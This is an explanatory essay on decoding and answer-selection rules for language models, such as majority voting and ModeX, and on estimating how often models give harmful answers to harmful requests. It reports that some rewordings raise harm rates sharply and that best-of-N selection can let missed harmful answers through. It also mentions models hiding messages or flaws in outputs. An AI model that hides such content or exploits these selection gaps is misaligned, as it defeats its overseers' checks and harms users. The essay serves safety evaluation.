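# Choosing a language model's most typical answer: protection against rare harm and the loss of unusual correct answers

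## What it means to return a model's most typical answer

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A procedure called the decoder then picks one, and the two steps repeat until the answer is complete. The decoder usually picks partly by chance, so the same prompt produces different answers. Most of the answers are similar. Some are wrong, a few may do harm, and occasionally one is better than all the others.

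Anyone who builds a product on such a model has to decide which of these answers the user gets. The system can return the first answer, or it can use more computation to generate several and return the one most like the rest. Supporters of the second method value it because harmful and erratic answers are often rare, so choosing the most typical answer tends to exclude them. Critics object that it also excludes new ideas and correct but unusual answers. Both claims depend on what "typical" means, and the word has more than one meaning, with differences that matter for safety.

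### One question, five answers

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give the example of a customer-support system handling a refund request. The model has four possible next tokens, each of which triggers an action. Looking up the order has a probability of 63.7%, escalating the case 20.2%, asking a question 14.2% and denying the request 1.9%. A sampling decoder draws at random in those proportions, so about one customer in fifty gets a refusal. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so every customer gets a lookup. The temperature setting sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw without changing the model's raw scores. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of a refusal falls to 0.1%, and at 2 it rises to 7.9%.

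A written answer takes hundreds of such draws, and each one depends on the tokens before it, so a single implausible token can make the rest of the answer worse. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts the combined probability of implausible tokens at perhaps 3% per step. Over 500 steps, a decoder is then almost certain to draw at least one. The calculation is rough because real steps are not independent, but it explains why deployed systems usually exclude the least probable tokens before drawing.

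Suppose a shop sells pens at three for $2, and someone asks a model five times what twelve pens cost. Each response is a sample, meaning an answer drawn at random from all those the model could give. Two samples reach the correct final answer, $8, and the other three reach $6, $18 and $24. A majority vote returns the most common final answer, so it returns $8, even though fewer than half the samples agree on it. Picking one of the five at random would be right two times in five. Greedy decoding would produce a separate answer, which might match any of the five or none.

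If the three wrong samples had instead all made the same mistake and multiplied twelve by two, the vote would have returned the wrong answer, $24. Two of the five samples would still have been right, but the three matching errors would have outvoted them.

Wang and colleagues introduced majority voting for language models in 2022 under the name self-consistency. The model writes out its reasoning before each answer, but only the answers are counted. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), 40 samples per problem raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a Google model of the time, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The guide explains that a correct answer can win the vote even if the model gives it only 30% of the time, as long as the wrong answers are scattered. Extra samples don't always help, although the guide states that accuracy rises steadily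 with their number. If the model's most common answer to a problem is wrong, more samples make that answer more likely to win. In *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026), Yang, Li and colleagues found that a very small model did worse on a mathematics test with voting than with greedy decoding.

### The most probable text is rarely a typical one

A model's most probable text can be very unlike its typical output, so a better search for that text would not do the job of a vote. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) illustrates this with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. In 100 flips, the most likely sequence is all heads, because heads is more likely on every flip, but its probability is only 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 6.5 in 10²³. Any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails is about eleven million times less likely than that, but there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ such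 sequences, and their combined probability is about 8%. Sequences with between 50 and 70 heads have a combined probability of about 97%, so someone who flips this coin 100 times will nearly always see close to 60 heads and practically never see all heads.

Information theory makes this precise with the typical set, which contains the sequences whose probability is close to 2^(−NH), where N is the number of flips and H is the entropy, the average surprise per flip in bits (0.97 for this coin). As N grows, the typical set accounts for nearly all the probability. The all-heads sequence has only 0.74 bits of surprise per flip, so it falls outside the set under any reasonably tight definition of "close".

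Different texts can have the same meaning, so a model's most probable text may not express its most probable meaning. Suppose someone asks a model whether a dose is safe, and its answer opens with "Yes" 60% of the time and "No" 40% of the time. After "Yes", the model has many possible continuations, and the most likely one has a probability of 50%. After "No", it writes the same sentence 90% of the time. The most probable single text is then the "No" answer, at 36%, against 30% for the most probable "Yes" answer, even though the most probable meaning is "Yes". Greedy decoding also produces a "Yes" answer, because it picks the likelier opening and never compares complete texts. "The mode", or most probable answer, can therefore mean either the most probable single text or the most probable group of texts with the same meaning, and the two can contradict each other on a question of safety.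 Majority voting estimates the most probable group.

Machine translation researchers were the first to find that a model's single most probable text can be a bad one. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, wrote a search procedure that always finds a translation model's most probable output, and ran it on 2,169 English sentences. For 51.8% of them, the most probable German translation was empty. Greedy decoding missed the most probable output for nearly three quarters of the sentences but gave far better translations, scoring 29.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, against 2.1 for the exact search. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, drew 1,000 samples per sentence and found that the empty translation was rare among them. They concluded that the most probable text holds so little of the total probability that one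 can consider it "essentially arbitrary". Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, found that the most probable output of a larger model, LLaMA-7B, could still be degenerate, and argued that contaminated training data can cause this even if the model fits its data perfectly.

Eikema and Aziz recommended another rule, minimum Bayes risk decoding, which draws many samples, compares each candidate with the others on some measure of similarity, and returns the candidate with the highest average. When the candidates are the samples themselves, the winner is the medoid, the sample most similar on average to the rest. Majority voting is the special case where two answers count as fully similar if their final answers match and fully dissimilar otherwise. If only identically worded texts count as similar, the rule becomes a search for the single most probable text, as Aboulalaâ points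 out. The choice of similarity measure therefore determines what "typical" means, though it is easy to overlook because it looks like a technical detail.

None of these measures assesses whether an answer is true. A high probability under the model means "typical, not correct", as Aboulalaâ puts it, because training rewards a model for matching its corpus and has no term for whether a statement is true.

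An operator can choose among finished answers even when the decoder can't be adjusted. Several leading models now reject any change to their sampling settings. The documentation of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.7, which ignores temperature. An operator can't use greedy decoding with such a model, but can still pay for sixteen answers to the same prompt and compare them.

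### How ModeX votes on free text

Two summaries of an article almost never match word for word, so counting identical answers fails to identify the most typical one. *ModeX* (Choi and Li, 2026) solves this problem without using a second model to judge the samples.

The method first scores every pair of samples for overlap. It divides the number of distinct words the two texts share by the number of distinct words in the two combined, does the same for two-word and three-word sequences, and adds the three fractions. Identical texts score 3, and texts with no words in common score 0. The samples then form a network, with the scores as the strengths of its links.

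Spectral clustering then splits the network in two. It gives each sample a number, and the numbers must add up to zero and have a fixed overall size, so they can't all be equal. For every pair of samples, it multiplies the strength of their link by the squared difference between their numbers, and it chooses the numbers that make the sum of these products as small as possible. Strongly linked samples therefore end up with nearly the same number. Samples with numbers at zero or above form one group, and those with negative numbers form the other.

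ModeX decides whether to accept a split by computing its conductance, which is the total strength of the links that the split cuts, divided by the total link strength of all the samples in the more weakly linked group. If the conductance is below 0.8, ModeX keeps the group with more samples, drops the other and tries to split again. Otherwise, it stops and returns the sample with the strongest links to the rest of the surviving group. Choi and Li call this sample the centroid, but it is the group's medoid.

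The 0.8 threshold is loose. Sixteen samples that are all equally similar to one another contain no groups, yet splitting them into eight and eight gives a conductance of 0.53, which passes the test. The surviving group can therefore be either a real majority with a common view or the result of an arbitrary split.

Shared words are also a weak measure of shared meaning. ModeX scores the similarity of "the drug is safe for children" and "the drug is not safe for children" at 1.71 out of 3, but scores the first sentence and "children can take this medicine without danger" at 0.08. Choi and Li acknowledge that their method may reject a good answer because of its wording. The reverse error seems worse for a safety rule, because an answer that contradicts the majority can be grouped with it for using similar words, and ModeX might even return that answer.

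They tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, with 16 samples per problem. HumanEval has 164 programming problems with tests that the code must pass. MATH-500 is a set of mathematics problems, and they used the first 300.

| Rule for choosing the answer | HumanEval | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Single sample (average of 16 runs) | 69.9% | 71.0% |
| Sample with the most probable tokens on average | 73.2% | 78.0% |
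| ModeX | 75.6% | 78.0% |
| ModeX-Lite | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Highest score from a reward model | not tested | 82.0% |

ModeX-Lite splits the samples during generation. Every 100 tokens, it compares the unfinished samples and drops the less representative ones. A reward model is a separate model trained to score answers.

ModeX clearly beats a single sample here, but it is harder to say how much of the gain comes from finding a consensus. On mathematics, picking the sample whose tokens were most probable on average, without comparing samples with each other, does exactly as well. When Choi and Li replaced word overlap with two standard measures of similar meaning, accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 71.3% and 70.7%, which is no better than a single sample. Their comparison also omits a majority vote on the final answers, the obvious alternative for mathematics. The reward model's four-point lead amounts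 to twelve problems in 300, a first hint of how many correct answers a typicality rule can miss among its own samples. The gains did carry over to somewhat stronger models. With eight samples, Qwen2.5-32B went from 76.2% to 78.7% on the same problems.

All these figures count correct answers. Choi and Li argue for reliability, and none of their tests measures whether ModeX returns fewer harmful ones.

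Choosing answers by similarity of meaning worked better in another study, but only on mathematics. Ahmed and Elafifi (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, convert each answer into a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, group the results, and return the medoid of the largest group (for mathematics, its most common final answer). Across three small models, this raised accuracy on 50 mathematics problems by 10 to 29 points. On open-ended prompts it added at most 0.3 points on a ten-point scale, because almost all of the 64 samples for a typical prompt fell into one group. Ahmed and Elafifi attribute this to the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, because the raw version of the same model gave varied answers. "A vote over a model's samples can only help when the samples disagree", they write. If an assistant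 gives much the same advice each time, a vote can remove little, and it will return that advice even if it is harmful.

### What each side would have to show

Choi and Li's method assumes that "hallucinations and erroneous outputs are more likely to manifest as sparse outliers". *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026) states a similar premise: "Correct answers cluster while errors disperse". On this view, a model mostly does the right thing and occasionally goes wrong because of an unlucky token. If that is how models fail, returning the most typical answer is an easy fix.

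Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, consider harms that no inspection of an answer can reveal, such as a message hidden in ordinary prose or a deliberate weakness in code. They conclude that "responses should be considered safe only if multiple models could have generated them". They grant that this "may discard unique or seemingly superior outputs" but accept the loss because a lone "genius" model could also be the malicious one. Their argument assumes several models, some of them trustworthy, so it applies only partly to sixteen samples from one model, which all share that model's defects. Both proposals aim to keep a system close to ordinary behaviour, as do quantilizers, rules that draw at random from the best-scoring part of a trusted source of actions.

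Critics point to prompts where the model's usual answer is bad. On these prompts, according to *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), "more samples only reinforce the wrong vote". Yang and colleagues use the term "hidden cost" for the correct greedy answers that voting replaces with wrong ones. Both works concern questions with a known right answer. A related worry is that voting also discards new ideas and minority views, but this needs separate evidence because those cases may have no known right answer.

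Choi and Li concede that if a model has settled on one particular falsehood, their method may reinforce it. They regard this as a fault of the model, not of the selection rule. They may be right, but the user still gets the wrong answer.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) measures the chance that two wrong samples for the same problem give the same wrong answer. In the pen example, that chance is 0 when the errors are $6, $18 and $24, and 1 when all three are $24. Althoubi used two Qwen3 models that can either reason at length before answering or skip the reasoning, and drew eight samples per problem on five benchmarks. Wrong answers coincided more often with reasoning switched on in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model, the chance rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on MATH-500 and from 0.65 to 0.77 on a four-option science test.

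Many errors therefore cluster, and reasoning makes them cluster more. This hurt voting less than one might expect, because reasoning also made the models wrong less often. The spread of errors can decide a vote only when fewer than half the samples are right, and reasoning cut the share of such problems by a factor of 2.7 on average. On MATH-500, taking a vote of eight samples instead of using one removed about a quarter of the errors for reasoning and non-reasoning models alike. Errors scatter often enough for voting to help on such tests, but not so reliably that anyone should assume they will on a new task.

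Harmful answers may not follow the pattern of arithmetic mistakes, so an average rate of harm is not enough to show that voting makes a model safer. One model might have a 1% chance of giving a harmful answer to any prompt, while another always gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts. A user who samples once per prompt would meet the same amount of harm from both, on average. Voting would remove nearly all of the harm from the first model and none from the second. Supporters of voting therefore need to show that harmful answers are a minority on the particular prompts where harm occurs, and that the harmless answers to those prompts count as alike under the chosen measure of similarity. If nine harmless samples split into groups of three while seven harmful ones form a single group, the harmful group is the largest and the vote selects a harmful answer.

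Pointing to a correct answer that lost a vote is weak evidence against voting, because a single sample would probably have missed it too. If the right answer appears in one sample out of ten, a system that samples once already fails nine times in ten, and voting removes only the remaining one-in-ten chance of success. To show a larger loss, critics must compare voting with a rule that would have found the answer. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) separates the question of whether a correct alternative is among the samples from the question of whether any method can pick it out. A method often can when there is a verifier, meaning a check on correctness that ignores how common an answer is, such as a proof checker or a test suite. In those cases, voting discards a correct answer the operator could have had. Medical advice and business plans usually have no such check, so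 an operator who sees fifteen similar answers and one odd one has to guess whether the odd one is wrong.

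## Measuring whether the harm is rare or common

A vote removes harm only from prompts where harmful answers are in the minority, so before using one, an operator needs to know the harm probability of individual prompts, meaning the chance that a single sample for a given prompt is harmful. Most safety tests can't measure this because they run each prompt only once or a few times, and a prompt with a harm probability of one in a thousand nearly always passes.

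### Ten thousand answers to one request

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, such as how to write a deceptive email that gets people to reveal their banking details. None of the requests uses a jailbreak, which is wording meant to get around a model's safety training. For each request, they generated one greedy answer and 10,000 samples at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A model trained as a judge scored every answer from 0 to 1, and they counted answers scoring 0.75 or higher as harmful.

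| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful greedy answer to about five of the requests but could produce a harmful answer to about 230. For some requests, the first harmful answer appeared only after thousands of samples. Supporters of voting are concerned with this kind of rare harm. It matters at scale because a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, produce one harmful answer a day on average.

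The table does not measure the benefit of greedy decoding, because it compares one greedy answer with 10,000 samples. Suppose each sampled answer to a request has a one in 5,000 chance of being harmful. A user who samples once gets a harmless answer 99.98% of the time, hardly worse than with greedy decoding, but 10,000 samples have an 86% chance of including at least one harmful answer. A fair test would compare the rate of harmful answers under greedy decoding with the rate for one random sample.

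Drawing ten thousand samples for each request also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If it mistook one harmless answer in 10,000 for a harmful one, it would flag 63% of requests even for a safe model. The result for Olmo-3-7B makes this less of a concern. Even if every request flagged for Olmo were a false alarm, the judge's error rate would be about 2 in 100,000, which would account for only 18 of the 74 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B. However, the judge may make more mistakes on one model's style of answer than on another's.

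### Estimating a small probability

Drawing 10,000 samples for every prompt is too expensive for routine testing. Angell and colleagues reduce the number with importance sampling, an established statistical method for rare events. They draw samples from a second model, called the proposal, which gives harmful answers far more often than the model under test, and then correct for the difference. With k samples x₁ to xₖ from the proposal, the estimate is:

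harm probability ≈ (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here h(xᵢ) is 1 if the judge rates sample xᵢ as harmful and 0 if not, p(xᵢ) is the sample's probability under the model being tested, and q(xᵢ) is its probability under the proposal.

Suppose only one harmful answer is possible. The tested model gives it once in 10,000 samples, and the proposal gives it once in five. Each harmful sample has a weight of 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005. In 500 samples from the proposal, about 100 are harmful, so the weights add up to 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the tested model's true rate. If the proposal produced 110 harmful samples, the estimate would only rise to 0.00011. 500 samples from the tested model itself would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answer.

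The estimate is right on average as long as the proposal can produce every harmful answer that the tested model can. It becomes erratic if the proposal rarely gives an answer that the tested model gives fairly often, because a single sample of that answer then has an enormous weight in the estimate. In the experiments, importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples. The method requires access to the model's parameters, so customers who can use a model only through a company's servers can't apply it.

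Deciding whether to vote is easier than measuring the probability of rare harm, since the operator only has to rule out that harm is common. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard range for an unknown probability. If n samples contain no harmful answer, the upper end of the range at 99% confidence is 1 − 0.005^(1/n). Twenty harmless samples therefore put the upper end below 24%, which is low enough for a vote to help if the vote counts all harmless answers as the same. To put it below one in 10,000, the operator would need about 53,000 harmless samples.

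Drawing no harmful samples never proves that the probability of harm is zero. In an example from Nazeri and colleagues, a prompt yielded no harmful samples at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0. They also search for harmful answers and add up their probabilities under the model, which gives a guaranteed lower limit on the probability of harm if the judge's labels are right. Such a limit could prove that harm is common on a prompt, but not that it is rare.

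### A new wording can change the result

Each of these estimates applies to one exact wording, and rewording a request can change the harm probability enormously. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the harm probability of Llama-3.1-8B was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the most harmful rewording. For Qwen2.5-7B, the same request went from 0.02% to 45%, which is close to the point where a vote would start to return harmful answers. An operator who tested only the original wording would have concluded that the harm was extremely rare.

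A better approach is to estimate the harm probability for many prompts and use the results to predict the worst case among new ones. If F is the share of prompts with a harm probability at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds it is 1 − Fⁿ. For voting, a natural threshold is one half, because above it most answers are harmful. Even if 99.9% of prompts are at or below that threshold, 1,000 new prompts have a 63% chance of including at least one above it. Angell and colleagues tested this formula on their 7,725 rewordings, using 30% of them to predict the rest, and the predictions were close. But they split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request could be in both parts, which makes the test easier than predicting harm on new subjects.

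Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, predict the risk of a new prompt without generating any answers to it. They measure risk by the number of samples it takes to get an unsafe one. If samples are independent and each has a 1% chance of being unsafe, this takes 100 samples on average, but there is about a one-in-ten chance of an unsafe answer within the first ten. They train a model to predict the number from the text of the prompt, then use a separate set of prompts to adjust the prediction until it is a lower bound for 90% of new prompts. They tested this on 99,442 half-finished sentences, using about 30 million completions by Llama 3.2 1B and an automatic classifier for toxic language. The bounds held for close to 90% of prompts.

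An operator could send prompts with low bounds for stronger checks. A high bound is harder to use because the 90% figure applies to all prompts together. Davidov and colleagues warn that it may not hold for a group of prompts selected for their high bounds, which are the ones an operator would most like to exempt from checks. The guarantee can also fail if users start sending different kinds of prompts.

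### Prompts on which a model wavers

A model nearly always refuses some requests, nearly always fulfils some, and refuses others only some of the time. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to each of four small models 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

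Larsen analysed Llama 3.1 8B in most detail. All 20 of the model's answers got the same label on 68% of the requests, and the label varied on the other 32%. On 17.7% of all requests, at least 16 of the 20 answers still shared a label, and on 14.3% no label reached 16. A vote would almost always choose the majority label on the 17.7%, but it would choose compliance wherever that was the majority label.

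Larsen doesn't report how often compliance was the majority, but other figures in the study narrow the range. Llama fully complied in 5.9% of its answers, or about 1,030. A majority takes at least 11 of 20 answers, so compliance can have been Llama's majority on at most 94 requests, or 11%. Across all four models, 454 of the 3,504 request-model pairs had at least one compliant answer, and for these the median expected number of attempts until the first compliance was two. If Larsen calculated this in the usual way, as one divided by the compliance rate, then the model complied in at least ten of its 20 answers in about half of the 454 pairs.

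When a model complied with a request at least once in 20 attempts, about half the time it complied in at least 10 of them. Twenty attempts will usually miss the one-in-a-thousand harm that Angell and colleagues found, so rare harm may well affect more requests than common harm does. But common harm produces far more harmful answers per request, and voting doesn't remove it.

Much of this compliance may not be very harmful. Llama complied most often with 112 requests that Larsen classed as copyright-related, such as asking for a passage from a protected book. It complied with these 45.9% of the time. Answers to self-harm requests were by far the most stable. The category figures are rough, because they imply about 132 unstable requests in the copyright, hacking and misinformation groups together, more than the 125 unstable requests in the whole set. Either the groups overlap or the figures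 come from different data.

The outcome of a vote can depend on how the operator groups the answers. One request for a copyrighted passage got ten refusals, seven partly helpful answers and three that fully complied. Refusals are the largest of the three groups, but if partial help and compliance count as one group, they tie with refusals at ten each. A request for harmful instructions got three refusals, nine partly helpful answers and eight that fully complied, so a vote would return a partly harmful answer under either grouping. Across the four models, the label changed on an average of 24.9% of requests, or 11.4% if partial help counts as refusal.

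Some of the changes are errors by the judge. Two judge models agreed on 89.1% of the answers that both labelled, and when Larsen kept only the answers on which they agreed, the share of requests with a change fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen also measured how often a smaller sample reproduces the majority label of all 20 answers. For Llama, one answer did so 92.5% of the time, three answers 95.1% and ten answers 97.8%. These figures show how many samples a vote needs to find the model's usual decision, which may or may not be safe.

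### Refusals at high temperature

Operators sometimes raise the temperature to get more varied writing, which makes unusual answers of every kind more likely, including failures to refuse. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, tested seven models, some of them released in 2026, on 2,650 prompts. For each prompt that a model refused under greedy decoding, they drew ten samples from that model at a temperature of 2.0. On average, 91.9% of the samples were still refusals. Depending on the model, between 14.5% and 38.2% of these prompts produced at least one coherent answer that was not a refusal. Not all of these answers were harmful, since about half of the 2,650 prompts were requests that a model should answer.

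Refusal therefore remained the common response, and a vote can remove such lapses. Similar wording among refusals may also help. On one set of harmful prompts, 87 of the 91 greedy refusals by Qwen2.5-7B began with the same few words, so a rule that measures shared words would probably give them high similarity scores. The advantage is smaller at a temperature of 2, where 43% of samples departed from the greedy opening within four tokens.

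Howard and colleagues restore refusals with less computation than a vote would need. Their system begins a greedy answer and compares its opening with a list of known refusal phrases. If the answer continues to match, the system returns it. Otherwise, it discards the attempt and samples normally. This raised the share of refusals from 91.9% to 98.3%. It added 2.2% to 4.3% to the typical response time for other prompts, whereas a vote of ten generates ten full answers. Like a vote, the system gives no protection on prompts where the model's usual answer is harmful.

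A low temperature isn't always safer. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) found that the failure rate of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, fell from about 8% at a temperature of 0 to about 3% at 0.8. The study counted both incoherent text and harmful answers as failures, and most of the model's failures at 0 were incoherent text. The failure rates of three other models hardly changed over the same range.

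Adversarial prompts can make the harmful answer the common one. In *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) sampled up to 20 candidates for a model's next reasoning step under such prompts, and even the safest fell short of their safety threshold.

### Harm after a vote

Larsen recommends voting for high-stakes uses but doesn't test whether it reduces harm. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests this on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist had marked which wrong options could plausibly lead to serious harm, delay or mismanagement if someone acted on them. Eight models answered each question once with greedy decoding and once by majority vote, usually over 20 samples.

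| Information given with the question | Dangerous errors, greedy | Dangerous errors, majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Retrieved reference text | 7.4% | 6.9% |
| Expert explanation with one distracting sentence | 2.8% | 2.8% |

The largest improvement was half a percentage point, or one question in 200. Voting helped so little because the samples rarely disagreed. On a scale where 100 means that every sample picks the same option, the eight models averaged 96.7 when they had no extra information. The improvement is measured against greedy answers, so voting might help slightly more in a system that currently returns one random sample, but the difference can't be large when the samples agree so often.

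The harm was also concentrated in a few questions. Wind and colleagues tested 34 models, and on each of the 15 worst questions, between 52.9% and 97.1% of the models chose a dangerous option. Those questions make up 7.5% of the set but, by a rough calculation from these figures, account for between a third and three fifths of all dangerous errors. Better information made far more difference than voting. When the models received a short explanation from a clinician who knew the right answer, dangerous errors across all 34 fell from 12.0% to 2.6%. No real system has such an explanation for every question, but the result shows how much room for improvement there was.

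Voting looks better in *SafeLawBench* (2025), a set of multiple-choice questions about safety and the law. Voting raised the average accuracy of 18 of 20 models compared with a single answer. The model with the most variable answers gained the most, while several models with stable answers, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, barely changed. This fits the radiology result, although the test doesn't measure how much harm the wrong answers would do.

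Both studies use multiple-choice questions, where a program can count identical answers. Nobody appears to have published a comparable measurement for free text, such as the share of harmful requests that still get a harmful answer after ModeX has chosen among 16 samples. The claim that voting makes a chatbot's written answers safer therefore rests mainly on how rare harmful samples are.

### What a test of typical answers misses

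A developer who tests only greedy or voted answers won't see the rare ones. Broadwater gave 90 risky prompts to four models at temperature 0, first with three runs per prompt, as is common in safety benchmarks, and then with 100. Every model had fewer failure-free prompts in the longer test. More runs give more chances to fail, so a clean result after three runs is weak evidence. Even greedy decoding can produce different answers to the same prompt, because small rounding differences in the hardware can change which token ranks highest. In Larsen's study, between 4.9% and 12.0% of requests, depending on the model, got different labels across five greedy runs, though some of those changes were the judge's mistakes.

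A short test can also rank models wrongly. With fewer than 1,000 samples per request, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to more of Angell and colleagues' requests than Llama-3.1-8B did. With more samples, Llama gave harmful answers to more requests than Qwen.

Broadwater multiplies the failure rate by the number of queries to predict how many failures a deployed system will produce. Gemma 3N E4B, a small Google model, gave harmful answers 5.4% of the time, so it would give about 5,400 in 100,000 queries as risky as those in the test. The average rate is useful for planning, but it isn't enough to tell whether a vote would help, because that depends on how the harmful answers are spread over the 90 prompts.

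Testing the voted answers is the right way to find out what users will see, provided every user gets one. The results no longer apply if the operator later returns single samples to save money. They also don't show how close each vote was. A prompt with a harm probability of 45% will often pass the same test as one with a harm probability of 0.001%, yet a slight rewording could make the first usually fail. An operator who votes has already generated all the samples, so it costs little more to have a judge label every one and to record the harmful share for each prompt alongside the winning answer.

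## Calculating what a vote does to rare harm and to rare correct answers

Once an operator has estimated a prompt's harm probability, they can use a short calculation to find the chance that a vote will return a harmful answer. The same calculation also works for a rare correct answer, because it depends only on how often an answer appears.

### The limit for any rule that picks one sample

A system that draws N samples and returns one of them can return a harmful answer only if at least one sample is harmful. If each sample has a probability ε of being harmful, the chance of returning a harmful answer is at most N × ε, however the system chooses. For sixteen samples and a harm probability of one in 10,000, the limit is 0.16%. If the samples are independent, the exact chance that at least one is harmful is 1 − (1 − ε)^N, which is slightly lower.

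The limit still allows a selection rule to be almost N times as likely as a single sample to produce a harmful answer, and some rules come close to that. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) analyses a common design that draws N answers, discards those that a safety model rejects, and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. The safety model misses some harmful answers. If the reward model scores those above every safe answer, the system returns one whenever one is among the N samples. If each sample has a 1% chance of being such an answer, the system returns one 63% of the time with 100 samples and 99% of the time with 500. Wachi and colleagues prove that this can happen even if both models have tiny average errors, because rare answers barely affect an average.

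The same limit applies to rare correct answers. If a model solves a problem in 1% of its samples, no rule that picks one of five samples can return the solution more than 4.9% of the time. A verifier could reach that rate, but a vote would return the solution far less often.

### A vote of five

Suppose a model has only two possible answers to a prompt, and one of them has a probability p of appearing in any sample. That answer wins a vote of five if it appears three, four or five times. There are ten ways to choose which three samples contain it, five ways to choose four, and one way to choose all five. Adding up the probabilities gives:

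chance of winning = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

| Chance in a single sample | Chance after a vote of 5 | Chance after a vote of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.12% | less than one in a billion |
| 20% | 5.8% | 0.04% |
| 45% | 41% | 31% |
| 60% | 68% | 85% |

For a rare answer, the first term of the formula is by far the largest, so halving p makes the answer about one-eighth as likely to win. When p is close to one half, the vote changes the probability very little. For example, one of the reworded requests that Angell and colleagues tested had a harm probability of 45%. A vote of five would return a harmful answer about 41% of the time, even if all the harmless answers counted as the same answer.

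Five votes cut the chance of a 20% answer to 5.8%, whether it is a set of instructions for hurting someone or the only correct diagnosis. Supporters of voting want the reduction in the first case, but changing the number of samples changes both chances by the same amount. The operator needs some other information about the answers to separate the two cases.

With more than two possible answers, the result also depends on how the votes for the other answers are divided. If the other answers all differ from one another, the 20% answer wins whenever it appears at least twice in five votes. If it appears once, all five answers tie and it has a one-in-five chance of being chosen. Its overall chance of winning is 34%, so the vote makes it more likely rather than less. This helps if the 20% answer is correct and the errors are scattered, but it hurts if the 20% answer is harmful and the harmless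 answers are scattered.

The formula therefore gives only a lower limit on an answer's chance of winning, as Liu points out in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026). An operator who wants to know the greatest possible risk of harm needs an upper limit, which the formula provides only if all the harmless answers count as alike.

Voting also helps less in finding the correct answer when many answers are plausible. *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) tested groups of 20 voters on 1,500 clinical cases with more than 100 possible diseases. The majority vote was only 1.8 percentage points more accurate than the best single model.

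### Condorcet's two conditions

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved a theorem about groups that choose between a right and a wrong option by majority vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its two conditions. Every voter must have the same probability of being right, which must be above one half (competence), and one voter's being right must not change the chance that another is (independence). If both conditions hold, a larger group (of odd size) is more likely to be right, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as it grows. If the voters are independent but each is more often wrong than right, the majority becomes more likely to be wrong as the group grows.

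Voters can fail to be independent even if they never speak to each other. If a convincing witness lies in court, the whole jury hears the same lie, so when one juror is wrong, others probably are too. One remedy is to apply the theorem separately to each possible set of shared facts, because once those facts are fixed, one juror's mistake doesn't change the probability of another's. But in the cases with a lying witness, each juror is more likely to be wrong than right, so the competence condition fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the fundamental tension between independence and competence.

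For a language model, the shared facts are the prompt and the model itself. With both fixed, each sample uses fresh random draws, so independence holds almost automatically, although Liu warns that a service that reuses hidden state between calls could break it. Competence is the greater concern. For safety, it requires harmful answers to be a minority on each prompt. With enough samples, the share of prompts on which the vote goes wrong becomes the share on which the model goes wrong more than half the time, plus half of any prompts that are exactly balanced.

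### More votes can mean more harm

This example uses 1,000 prompts. On 990 of them, each sample has a 1% chance of being harmful, and on the other ten, the chance is 60%. All harmful answers to a prompt count as one group and all harmless answers as another. The table gives the expected number of harmful answers if the system answers every prompt once.

| Samples per prompt | From the 990 prompts | From the 10 prompts | Total |
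|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 | 6.0 | 15.9 |
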